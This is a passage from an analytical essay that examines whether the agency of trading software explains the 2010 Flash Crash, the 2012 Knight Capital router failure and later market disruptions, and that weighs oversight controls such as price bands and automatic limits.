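Some individual shares crashed slightly later, for a different reason. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell used software that stopped trading when prices moved too far. It stopped at about 2:45, and the firms' staff had to decide whether to go on. Some suspected that the price data were wrong, and others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number withdrew. The only orders left in some shares were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post to meet a duty to quote and never expect anyone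 to accept. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

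The one-cent trades, the best-remembered part of the crash, are poor evidence that active software caused the damage. They happened after trading programs had switched themselves off and returned control to people, as the programs' owners intended.

### The volume-following rule

The press identified the mutual fund company as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. According to the investigators, its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The idea is sensible because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so a seller who stays at a small share of the volume should not move the price much.

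The program used volume as a proxy for liquidity, but on 6 May volume stopped being a good guide to the number of buyers, an extremal failure of the kind described earlier. If high-frequency traders pass 27,000 contracts back and forth, the market gains hardly any buyers, but the program would have to sell another 0.09 × 27,000 = 2,430 contracts under its rule. That is more than twice what the remaining buy orders could have absorbed at 2:45:28.

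The rule alone would not speed up the selling. Each contract the program sells adds one contract to the volume, which makes the program sell only 0.09 of a contract in the next minute. A sale of 1,000 would lead to 90 more, then about 8. For the selling to grow, each contract sold has to set off more than about 11 contracts of trading (1 ÷ 0.09). Other traders had to supply that, and the hot-potato trading shows how they could. In those 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. Albert "Pete" Kyle, a finance professor who studied the crash for the CFTC, makes the same connection in his slides for a talk, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He says the explosion in volume amplified the speed of the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

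The figure of 2,430 illustrates the rule and is not a count of contracts actually sold. The 27,000 trades occurred in the last 15 seconds before the pause, so a program tracking the previous minute's volume would have responded to them mostly after the price had reached its low. The program also seems to have fallen behind its target during the worst of the decline. If the 140,000 contracts that high-frequency traders handled between 2:41 and 2:44 were about a third of the volume, the total was around 420,000, and 9 percent of that is nearly 38,000. The program had sold only 35,000 by 2:45, including its sales in the first nine minutes.

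### The same seller's slower sale

The investigators compared the 6 May sale with an earlier one by the same company. In the 12 months before the crash, only two single-day sales in the E-mini were as large or larger, and the company made one of them. On that occasion it traded manually over the course of a day and also used several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, an average of under 250 a minute, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May, or about 3,750 a minute.

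At the earlier rate, the company would have sold little more than 3,000 contracts between 2:32 and the pause, about as many as high-frequency traders took on in the first few minutes. With some 32,000 fewer contracts for sale, fundamental traders would have bought and sold roughly equal amounts. This is good evidence that the price would not have fallen so far if the company had sold more slowly. It is not proof, because some of the fundamental buyers who took 50,000 contracts were presumably attracted by the lower price and might have bought less if it had not dropped.

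The comparison is less helpful for separating the effects of agency and the objective, because both changed between the sales. A person entered some of the earlier orders by hand, so the company's trading had less direct impact in Chan and colleagues' sense. The earlier programs also had a better objective, since they took price and time into account. The investigators do not say how many of the 75,000 contracts each method sold. Market conditions differed too, and the investigators describe 6 May as unusually turbulent even before the order.

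### Objections from the exchange and the seller

The day after the report came out, CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, defended the order as legitimate hedging. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million traded on the day of the crash. It also said that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that more than half of the order was sold while the market was rising. Waddell & Reed had made similar points in May. In a statement that FOW printed, it said that trades of this size "normally are absorbed easily in the market", and that since the E-mini rallied during its trade, the trade was apparently not causing the price movement.

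Both companies had an interest in the answer, but the arithmetic supports part of what they said. If the program sold 35,000 contracts before the pause, it sold the other 40,000 in the five and a half minutes after it, at about 7,300 a minute, compared with 2,600 a minute during the decline. The program therefore sold almost three times as fast while the market was rising as it had while the market was falling. Whether its selling could cause a crash must have depended on who else was in the market.

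The sale's share of the day's volume is a weaker argument, because what matters is how many buyers were present when the orders arrived. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far a sale of this size should move prices, using a formula they had fitted to more than 400,000 trades in individual shares and scaled up to the whole market. It predicts a fall of 0.61 percent, about an eighth of the actual fall of 5.12 percent. They suggest that the speed of the sale accounts for the difference, though their data did not let them measure its effect directly.

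The other example of a flash crash is hard to blame on algorithms. Three days after the stock market crash of October 1987, a large sale at the opening, which the press attributed to the investor George Soros, coincided with a 22 percent fall in S&P 500 futures. The formula predicts a fall of 6.27 percent. Prices rebounded within minutes, as in 2010. The E-mini did not yet exist, and people traded these futures by shouting at one another on the exchange floor.

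Other critics challenged the description of the program. Flood reported in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that the program belonged to the company's broker, Barclays Capital, and that people close to the trade said it had handled much larger orders many times without trouble. Eric Hunsader of Nanex, a market data firm, examined the trade records and thought the program clearly took price into account. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed both the trader and the broker and stood by its account.

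If the program did weigh price, the case against its objective would be weaker. But the two descriptions may be compatible. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the company's own trading data, found that about half of the program's orders were limit orders, which sell only at a stated price or better. A limit order to sell above the current price waits while the market falls and goes through when the market rises far enough. That would explain why the program fell behind its target in the decline and caught up in the recovery. It would also explain why the program looked price-sensitive to an outsider, even if nobody had set a price at which it should stop selling.

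### Whether high-frequency traders behaved differently

According to the official account, high-frequency traders first bought from the program and then dumped what they had bought. To find out whether this was unusual for them, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes identifying the accounts on each side. Of the more than 15,000 active accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day but kept small holdings, using only data from the three days before the crash. They labelled the 16 busiest of these accounts "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers".

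The 16 accounts together never held a net position above about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Their combined total stayed under 6,000 on all four days. The sale of 75,000 contracts was far more than they were ever willing to hold. Kyle concludes in the slides that their inventories were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues also measured how traders' holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. During the decline, this relationship changed for Market Makers but stayed statistically much the same as on the previous three days for High Frequency Traders, with one of the many coefficients changing significantly. High Frequency Traders kept trading as they usually did, which included buying the last contracts on offer just before the price rose and selling to the last buyers just before it fell. On ordinary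 days they made up 34 percent of aggressive buying, meaning purchases that accept a waiting seller's price, but 58 percent of it immediately before a price increase.

Unchanged behavior can still cause harm. These programs routinely sold off contracts within minutes, which led them to sell about 2,000 into a market with few buyers, and prices fell further as they sold. The Market Makers held on to their contracts until after the pause. Failing to detect a change over a 13-minute decline also doesn't prove that nothing changed. But the finding does count against the idea that these programs adapted to the crisis in some new and dangerous way.

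This study is not an independent check on the official report. An early version supplied part of the report's account of the E-mini, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. But the study adds the comparison with earlier days, which makes it stronger evidence about behaviour than the report alone.

### Broken arbitrage and the five-second pause

Arbitrageurs buy an asset where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which keeps prices in different markets close together. When the E-mini fell, they bought it and sold SPY or the underlying shares. This brought demand from outside Chicago to the E-mini, but it also spread the fall to the stock market. In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer what they call suggestive evidence that a breakdown of this arbitrage made the crash worse. When arbitrage breaks down, a seller in one market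 depends on the buyers already there. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article on the research, the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash.

Aldrich and colleagues estimate that the link between the E-mini and SPY broke down at roughly 2:44:27. By then the E-mini had been falling steeply for more than three minutes, so the broken link may explain why the last minute was so severe but not how the fall began. They suggest that some arbitrageurs could no longer add to their positions. These traders had been buying E-minis and selling shares in a market that moved only one way, and the clearing firms that guarantee their trades limit the size of such positions. If that is right, limits that protected individual firms also removed buyers from the market.

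The exchange's own control, Stop Logic, pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders is about to move the price outside a set range, which was 6 index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but none are filled. The exchange then sets a new starting price by auction. On 6 May the process took five seconds and, according to the official report, gave buyers time to return.

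The sell program kept running, so the recovery can't be due to anyone switching it off. The timing points strongly to the pause, but Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the pause alone caused the recovery. They found that some trades in SPY outside the main exchanges had been reaching the public data feed late since about 2:42:45. For three and a half minutes, these old prices appeared unlabeled among current ones. The market turned clearly upward about 15 seconds after E-mini trading resumed, when the stream of old prices also stopped for a few seconds. They think that fast traders may have withdrawn because they could not tell which price was right, and returned when the confusion cleared. They call this preliminary and say the delays could equally have been a result of the heavy trading. The official investigators did not consider data delays the primary factor. The pause may have been necessary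 for the recovery, but one event in which several things happened in the same minute can't show that it was sufficient.

### The Sarao case

In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places large orders without intending to trade, to make other traders believe that many people want to sell. Sarao's program allegedly usually added sell orders for 2,400 contracts, 600 at each of four price levels some distance above the lowest asking price, and kept them from being filled.

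To test whether orders like these move prices, Aldrich and colleagues compared the imbalance between sell and buy orders with the price change over the next five seconds on 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. Adding 2,400 sell orders at those levels was associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. Even if Sarao had placed a fresh set of orders every five seconds from 2:32 until the pause, the estimated effect would total only about 2 basis points, while the E-mini fell about 500. Similar imbalances had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

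The statistics describe average effects, and Aldrich and colleagues admit they can't rule out that a program watched for distant imbalances and left the market because of them. Their result still makes spoofing unlikely to be the main cause. Sarao could have broken the law by spoofing even if he didn't cause the crash.

### Grading the sell program and the high-frequency traders

Investors usually choose an execution program from a broker's menu. In testimony that the CFTC published in May 2010, its chairman explained that a client can set the period for the sale and the maximum share of trading volume the program may take up, then click "OK". His description and the trading records are enough to grade the sell program on the scale from the previous section. The high-frequency programs are harder to grade because nobody outside the firms has seen their code.

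| Characteristic | Sell program | High-frequency traders |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: people set the total, the 9 percent target and the rule | Unknown: the records do not show whether people wrote the rules or the programs learned them |
| Directness of impact | High: nobody approved individual orders | High: they traded several times a second |
| Goal-directedness | Medium: a formula tracked a share of volume | Medium or high: they reliably traded just before price changes and kept holdings small |
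| Long-term planning | Medium: a fixed total linked the sales | Low or medium: limits on holdings linked trades over short periods |

If the high-frequency traders' limits on their holdings justify a rating of medium for planning, these traders had at least as much agency as the sell program. If not, the two can't be ranked by agency. No reading of the records clearly gives the sell program more agency, yet the investigators identify it as the trigger. The high-frequency traders cushioned the fall at first and made it worse later.

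These grades are hard to reconcile with the popular picture of an intelligent system that went out of control. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the sell algorithm "the face of evil behind the crash". According to the official account, the program followed a rule with one main number until it had sold everything it was supposed to sell. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* comes closer to that account when it describes the order as "large but basically unremarkable".

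### The reply that many simple systems interacted

Someone who believes that agency causes harm can accept all this and reply that no single program needed much agency for the crash to happen. The harm came from many simple systems reacting to one another faster than people could follow, and the same would presumably happen with more capable systems.

The first part of the reply fits the evidence well. The sell program ran for nine minutes before the steep fall and for more than five minutes after it without causing another. The high-frequency traders had behaved much the same way on the three previous days. The crash required both the program and these traders, along with nervous investors and a shortage of buyers.

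Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation that shows very simple traders can cause a crash. Two high-frequency traders follow a single rule. When the price drops by at least two ticks over two steps (a tick is the smallest possible price change), they sell to everyone bidding the best price and then offer to trade one tick lower. They do the reverse when the price rises. A third participant represents the rest of the market and places random orders. Each run simulates about 17 minutes of trading, and a move of 5 percent within a minute counts as a crash. In one version the random orders are balanced, and in the other they lean towards selling, to imitate the Waddell & Reed order.

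| Chance that "everybody else" acts at each step | Runs with a crash, balanced orders | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0% | 2% |
| 50 percent | 53% | 68% |
| 20 percent | 72% | 85% |
| 0.1 percent | 100% | 100% |

The simulated traders do not learn or plan, but they still crash the market once other participants become scarce. This result is partly built in, because their rule makes them push the price further in whichever direction it is already moving. They also have no limit on their holdings, whereas real high-frequency traders clearly had one. The simulation shows that simple rules could produce such a crash, but it can't show that they caused the 2010 crash.

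The second part of the reply doesn't support the claim about agency. If simple programs are enough, the danger may come from their number, speed and similarity, which are separate from agency. The simulation varies the proportion of high-frequency traders but not their abilities, so it can't show whether more capable programs would do more harm. The nearest thing to a real comparison is Waddell & Reed's earlier sale, in which programs that took more into account apparently did less harm.

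If the whole market were graded as one system, it would score high on directness of impact. But nobody built or trained the market to make prices fall, and its participants wanted different things. Calling the market an agent would add nothing to the explanation that its participants reacted to one another.

### Changing one factor at a time on 6 May

A sell program with a better objective would have slowed down when prices fell or buyers grew scarce. It could have had as much agency, or slightly more, since it would have had more to consider. The five-hour sale and the arithmetic on the imbalance suggest that slowing down would have prevented most of the fall. This conclusion would be firm if not for the dispute over whether the program already considered price.

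Stronger oversight might have had the same effect. The seller could have set a price below which the program had to stop, and the exchange could have paused trading earlier than 2:45:28. The recovery after the actual pause offers some support for this, despite the doubts about timing already mentioned. Regulators soon extended such pauses to individual shares. But the firms' own automatic stops helped to empty the share market at the same moment, so more stopping is not always better. It seems to matter whether trading pauses for everyone at once or firms withdraw separately.

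The sell program could have been made less agentic only by reducing its direct impact, because it had few other features of agency to remove. A trader approving each order might well have hesitated at 2:44, and the manual part of the earlier sale is consistent with that. But people were not a reliable safeguard elsewhere. Some firms that returned to manual trading that afternoon could cover only a few stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold, and the 1987 sale caused a larger fall even though people were involved at every step. The Flash Crash is therefore fairly good evidence that a crude objective in a thin market can do great damage, and weak evidence that letting software act without approval adds to the damage. It is no evidence that planning or underspecification made the fall worse.

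## Ruling out a software fault in the Knight Capital failure

The sell program in the Flash Crash did roughly what its users had asked, but the software that nearly ruined Knight Capital two years later did not. On 1 August 2012 Knight, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares, traded 397 million shares by mistake in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. According to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012), a group of investors saved the firm with $400 million, but customers stayed away for more than a few days after the accident.

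The usual misreading is that the software had an aim of its own, as the word "rogue" suggests. The word appears in the title of WatersTechnology's *Risk Management a Challenge When Algos Go Rogue* and in the original title of an academic study that Themis Trading discussed on its blog, *The Rogue Algorithm and its Discontents*. Before counting the Knight Capital failure as evidence about agency, an assessor has to find out whether the software was pursuing anything or had simply broken.

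The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the order of 16 October 2013 that settled the SEC's charges. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### How the router came to send orders without end

The software was a router named SMARS. Other parts of Knight's system passed it a customer's order, known as a parent order, and it sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges to obtain the shares. The fault took nine years to develop:

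1. SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. As exchanges filled the child orders, a counter added up the shares, and Power Peg stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight gave up using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete. Nobody retested it, so nobody noticed.
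3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which kept Power Peg and did not get the replacement.
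5. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously.

Another part of Knight's system did register that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

The mistakes were dangerous only in combination. Power Peg would not have run if the programmers had chosen a new flag, and it would have stopped after buying or selling the right number of shares if the counter had still worked.

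The router turned 212 parent orders, which came from customers, into over 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. It made about 19,000 trades per parent order and 1,500 a second. (The SEC's 2013 press release describes the 4 million as orders, but the settlement describes them as executions.) By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them.

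### Telling a malfunction from the pursuit of a goal

A bug can look like a badly chosen objective from the outside, since either can make software do a huge amount of something nobody wanted. The boat-racing system described earlier also kept repeating itself, but it earned points by doing so. SMARS was supposed to obtain a fixed number of shares, so every trade beyond that number was a failure at its task as well as something Knight didn't want.

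Power Peg also seems to fail the test for agency from Kenton and colleagues, which is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Even with its counter, Power Peg was at best like the thermostat they discuss, which reacts to a single measurement by a fixed rule. Without the counter, it did not react even to that, and would have sent the same stream of orders whether the exchanges filled all of them or none.

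The other seven servers provide the best evidence. They had the same task, speed and overseers as the eighth, and no person approved their orders either, yet they worked properly. Then Knight's staff, trying to fix the problem, removed the new code from them. The flag now started Power Peg on those servers too, and they began to fail in the same way. This was close to a controlled experiment, because the harm appeared only where the old code could run, even though all the servers acted on the market equally directly throughout.

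Some philosophers would object to calling this a malfunction. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software cannot fail the way a worn-out tool can, because a faulty program still carries out its design and the error lies in that design. On this view, the eighth server worked as designed. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this assumes engineers control a machine completely through one self-contained piece of software. They argue that, in practice, creating and running a program involves many people and steps, and its performance can go wrong without a design error or a hardware failure.

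Knight's failure involved both a software fault and a deployment error. The 2005 change to the counter was a design error, while the new code was apparently sound and failed to help only because a technician had not copied it to one machine. Which error was to blame matters less for the question of agency than it may seem, because a calculator with a wrong formula also follows its instructions exactly, and nobody would conclude that it wants the wrong answer.

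### Grading the router before and after the fault

The scale used for the Flash Crash programs also applies here. The SEC's description contains no sign of a learned component, so the grades are based on the assumption that people wrote all the rules.

| Characteristic | Power Peg with its counter | Power Peg without its counter |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: people wrote the rules | Low: people wrote the rules |
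| Directness of impact | High: nobody approved the child orders | High: nobody approved the child orders |
| Goal-directedness | Medium: the counter tracked progress towards a total | Low: no measured quantity guided the output |
| Long-term planning | Medium: the total linked the child orders | Low: each order ignored the others |

The fault lowered two of the grades and raised none, so the version that did the damage had less agency than the version that worked. This weakens the Knight failure as evidence that harm rises with agency. It doesn't show that low agency is dangerous, because a different fault might have left the counter alone and corrupted something else.

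Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from bugs, so by their own standard the Knight Capital failure is also weak evidence that agency causes harm. They acknowledge, however, that other scholars count bugs among the ways people lose full control of a system.

### The controls that failed

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the accident. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails reporting an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

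Once trading began, the unwanted shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million. The SEC found that Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop orders. The final position, counting both shares owned and shares owed, was about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. If the position grew at a steady rate, it rose by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in the first second.

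Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the positions came from. They also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they searched for the fault while the router kept trading.

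Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks generated live quotes from data left over from a weekend test. Knight changed the system responsible but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

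An automatic stop on the account would probably have made the largest difference. A $2 million trigger may have been too low for normal business, but at the steady rate above, even a $100 million trigger would have halted the router after about 40 seconds. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its final position, which would be $7 million on a $100 million position. This estimate is rough because orders already on their way would have added to the total, but only a loss many times larger would have threatened the firm.

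### The SEC's counterfactuals and an engineer's objection

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check of the deployment" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the accident. It also thought that including the e-mails in routine monitoring could have prevented it, and that a test in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter. These measures all concern how people test and supervise software, and none would have changed the router's objective or its agency.

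In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large web systems, warns against reading the order this way. He points out that the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, and that listing what people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. Nobody outside the firm learned why the technician believed the new code was on all eight servers, or whether staff were used to similar e-mails that meant nothing. He considers the disastrous repair an ordinary decision, since engineers who see trouble just after installing new code often go back to the previous version.

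His objection weakens the SEC's claim about the double-check. If the technician had relied on a screen that wrongly reported success, a second technician might have trusted the same screen. The objection does less to weaken the claim about the missing automatic stop. A commenter on Allspaw's article pointed out that the SEC had required such limits before the accident, so the regulator was not inventing a standard in hindsight. A limit on the firm's total position also works without anyone understanding the fault, which is a considerable advantage here because the people trying to understand the fault made it worse.

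### The argument from directness

Someone who thinks agency contributed can accept that a bug caused the failure and still ask why it cost $460 million. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight's router acted with no person in between, and directness of impact is one of the four characteristics. INSEAD Knowledge reported that exchange floor officials noticed the unusual trades and warned Knight, but it argued that the computers worked too fast to leave much time to stop them.

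Min and Borch (2022) make a more general version of the argument in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, based on 189 interviews with people in the industry and fieldwork at a trading firm. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, each part's output feeds straight into the next, so people have little time or opportunity to intervene. Perrow also thought extra safety features could increase the danger by making a system more complex or its operators overconfident.

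A clerk who took five seconds to approve each order would have let through only 540 orders in 45 minutes, even if the clerk never noticed that they were repeating. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so the total would have been 54,000 shares instead of 397 million. Making the system's impact less direct in this way would therefore have prevented nearly all of the loss.

Some of the harm spread beyond Knight, as the claim about agency would predict. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that the stocks Knight was accumulating rose by about 4 percent during the accident, and those it was selling fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal, and large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a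 week. However, most of the damage was immediate and fell on Knight. Other traders gained from better prices.

But the argument conflates speed with directness. Suppose the router had sent one child order a minute for each of the 212 parent orders, still with nobody approving them. It would have acted just as directly, but in 45 minutes it would have traded under a million shares, about a quarter of 1 percent of the actual total. Speed, which is not on Chan and colleagues' list, explains most of the difference between a small error and a ruinous one.

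Approving every order was also never realistic for a firm with a tenth of the market. An automatic limit would have acted as fast as the router and prevented most of the loss, without making the router any less direct. Min and Borch reach a similar view about individual firms, despite their interest in Perrow. They recommend the practices of organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's. The loss could not have happened without the router's directness, but the seven updated servers show that directness did no harm until there was a fault for it to amplify.

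### A rule that was already in force

US law already required better oversight, which is a difficulty for the oversight explanation. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Under the rule, a broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set limit on its capital or that look erroneous or duplicated (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). It must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

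The SEC had foreseen a very similar accident. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, describes a hypothetical algorithm that malfunctions and sends the same order 1,000 times a second. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the orders would be worth $720 million. Brokers had to comply with most of the rule by July 2011 and with the rest by the end of that November, eight months before Knight's router failed.

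Knight had examined its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, Knight's compliance staff largely listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply. This wording did not meet the rule's requirements, though he believed he was certifying compliance.

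Knight had little official help in interpreting "reasonably designed". According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay*, the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. The Knight case was also the agency's first enforcement action under it, although exchanges had brought their own cases. SEC staff published *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* in April 2014, six months after the settlement.

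A defender of the agency claim could argue that if firms ignore or misread such rules, regulators should restrict what software may do by itself. Knight's case gives that argument some support, because firms largely checked their own compliance and Knight still had no working limit. But the case does not show that limits are ineffective, since Knight never connected one to the router.

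## Testing the oversight explanation on markets that tightened controls

After 2010, regulators and exchanges added many more controls, while trading programs kept sending orders without a person approving each one. If weak oversight was the main cause of the earlier damage, later disruptions should have been smaller, or should have happened mainly where controls were missing or badly set. If agency mattered more, the controls should have made little difference.

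### How the controls work

A price band prevents trades in a share outside a range around its recent average price. US regulators introduced simple pauses for individual shares in June 2010 and approved a system of bands, called limit up-limit down, on 31 May 2012, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. For most large companies, the band extends 5 percent either side of the average over the previous five minutes. When the price reaches the edge, trading can continue inside the band. If the market does not move away from the edge within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* explains that, unlike an immediate pause, a price band lets the market recover by itself as soon as buyers or sellers return.

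A market-wide halt stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index has fallen 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. These two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. At 20 percent, trading ends for the day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the SEC's request, explains why an older version of the rule did not halt trading in the 2010 crash. The old rule's lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which fell about 9 percent, and that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the sell program started. Judging by the official timeline of the crash, the present rule would have halted trading at around 2:45, too late to prevent most of the fall in the E-mini but early enough to stop Accenture from trading at one cent.

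Pre-trade limits check an order before it reaches an exchange. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which sets out its case against Citigroup, distinguishes two kinds. A trader can override a soft block, which is a warning, but not a hard block. The US market access rule requires pre-trade limits.

Since January 2018, the European Union has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them cancel all their unexecuted orders at once in an emergency. This can shorten an accident, but someone has to notice it first.

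All four controls count as oversight under the rule adopted earlier, and none of them changes a program's goal or how far ahead it plans.

### The Treasury market in October 2014

On 15 October 2014 the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back within 12 minutes. A bond's yield, the return a buyer would earn, falls when its price rises. The yield on the 10-year bond dropped from 2.02 percent at 9:33 a.m. to 1.86 percent at 9:39 and was back at 1.99 percent by 9:45. Its range over the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. Only three days since 1998 had a wider range, and each followed major policy news.

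The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by staff from five US agencies, found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures came out at 8:30, and the yield fell 0.11 points in the next 25 minutes, although past reactions suggested a fall of about 0.02. The sharpest move came an hour after the figures, and the staff found no news to explain it. They also found no unusually large order like the one in 2010.

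The market had become thin. Between 9:30 and 9:45, the quantity of 10-year bonds that traders were offering to buy or sell was about 20 percent of its average for the year. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered few or no bonds for sale. Firms that trade with their own money, almost entirely by computer, kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered to trade fewer bonds. These firms accounted for more than half of the trading, as on ordinary days, and their share rose during the 12 minutes.

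Some firms were also trading with themselves, which can happen when a firm runs several programs at once and one buys what another is selling. Such trades made up 14.9 percent of 10-year bond trading on the main electronic platform while the price rose, compared with 5.6 percent on the staff's comparison days. They accounted for nearly a fifth of the excess of aggressive buying over aggressive selling. Exchanges offer a setting that blocks these trades, but not every firm had to use it. The staff could not establish whether self-trading had moved the price.

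No control stopped the market. The futures exchange had circuit breakers, but they did not interrupt trading, and the platforms for the bonds themselves had none. The exchanges did not cancel any trades, and the staff give no figure for losses. The price turned around in 2014 without a pause, which makes it harder to credit the five-second pause with the recovery in 2010. The 2014 episode also gives the oversight explanation only weak support, because although controls were missing from half of the market, nobody has shown which control would have helped.

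### Trading halts that spread trouble

The opening of the US stock market on 24 August 2015 was the first severe test of the price bands. Investors around the world were selling because they feared a sharp slowdown in China. Exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. The affected products averaged more than three pauses each, though 80 percent of all exchange-traded products had none.

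That morning, nearly half of the shares held by the funds did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off. The arbitrageurs who normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds could not tell what those shares were worth, and fund prices plunged. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that the SEC, in a preliminary study, blamed opening procedures and trading rules for worsening the turmoil.

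Delayed openings can't explain all the volatility, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq companies was also extremely volatile even though all the shares listed on Nasdaq opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses came after trading surged and the firms that usually offer to buy and sell withdrew. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, and heavily traded funds were less likely to.

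The exchanges later found a fault in the bands. If a security did not trade in the opening auction, its band started from the midpoint between the first buying and selling quotes, which could be far from a sensible price. A badly placed band can halt trading in a security that is only returning to its proper value. The exchanges changed the rule in July 2016.

Sterling's fall on 7 October 2016 raises a similar problem. Shortly after midnight in London, the pound fell nearly 10 percent against the dollar in about 40 seconds, more than the 6 percent that Frazier gives, and regained most of it within ten minutes. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) summarises an inquiry by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The inquiry attributed the fall to a combination of heavy selling at a quiet hour, traders hedging options,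 and sales for clients that the fall had triggered.

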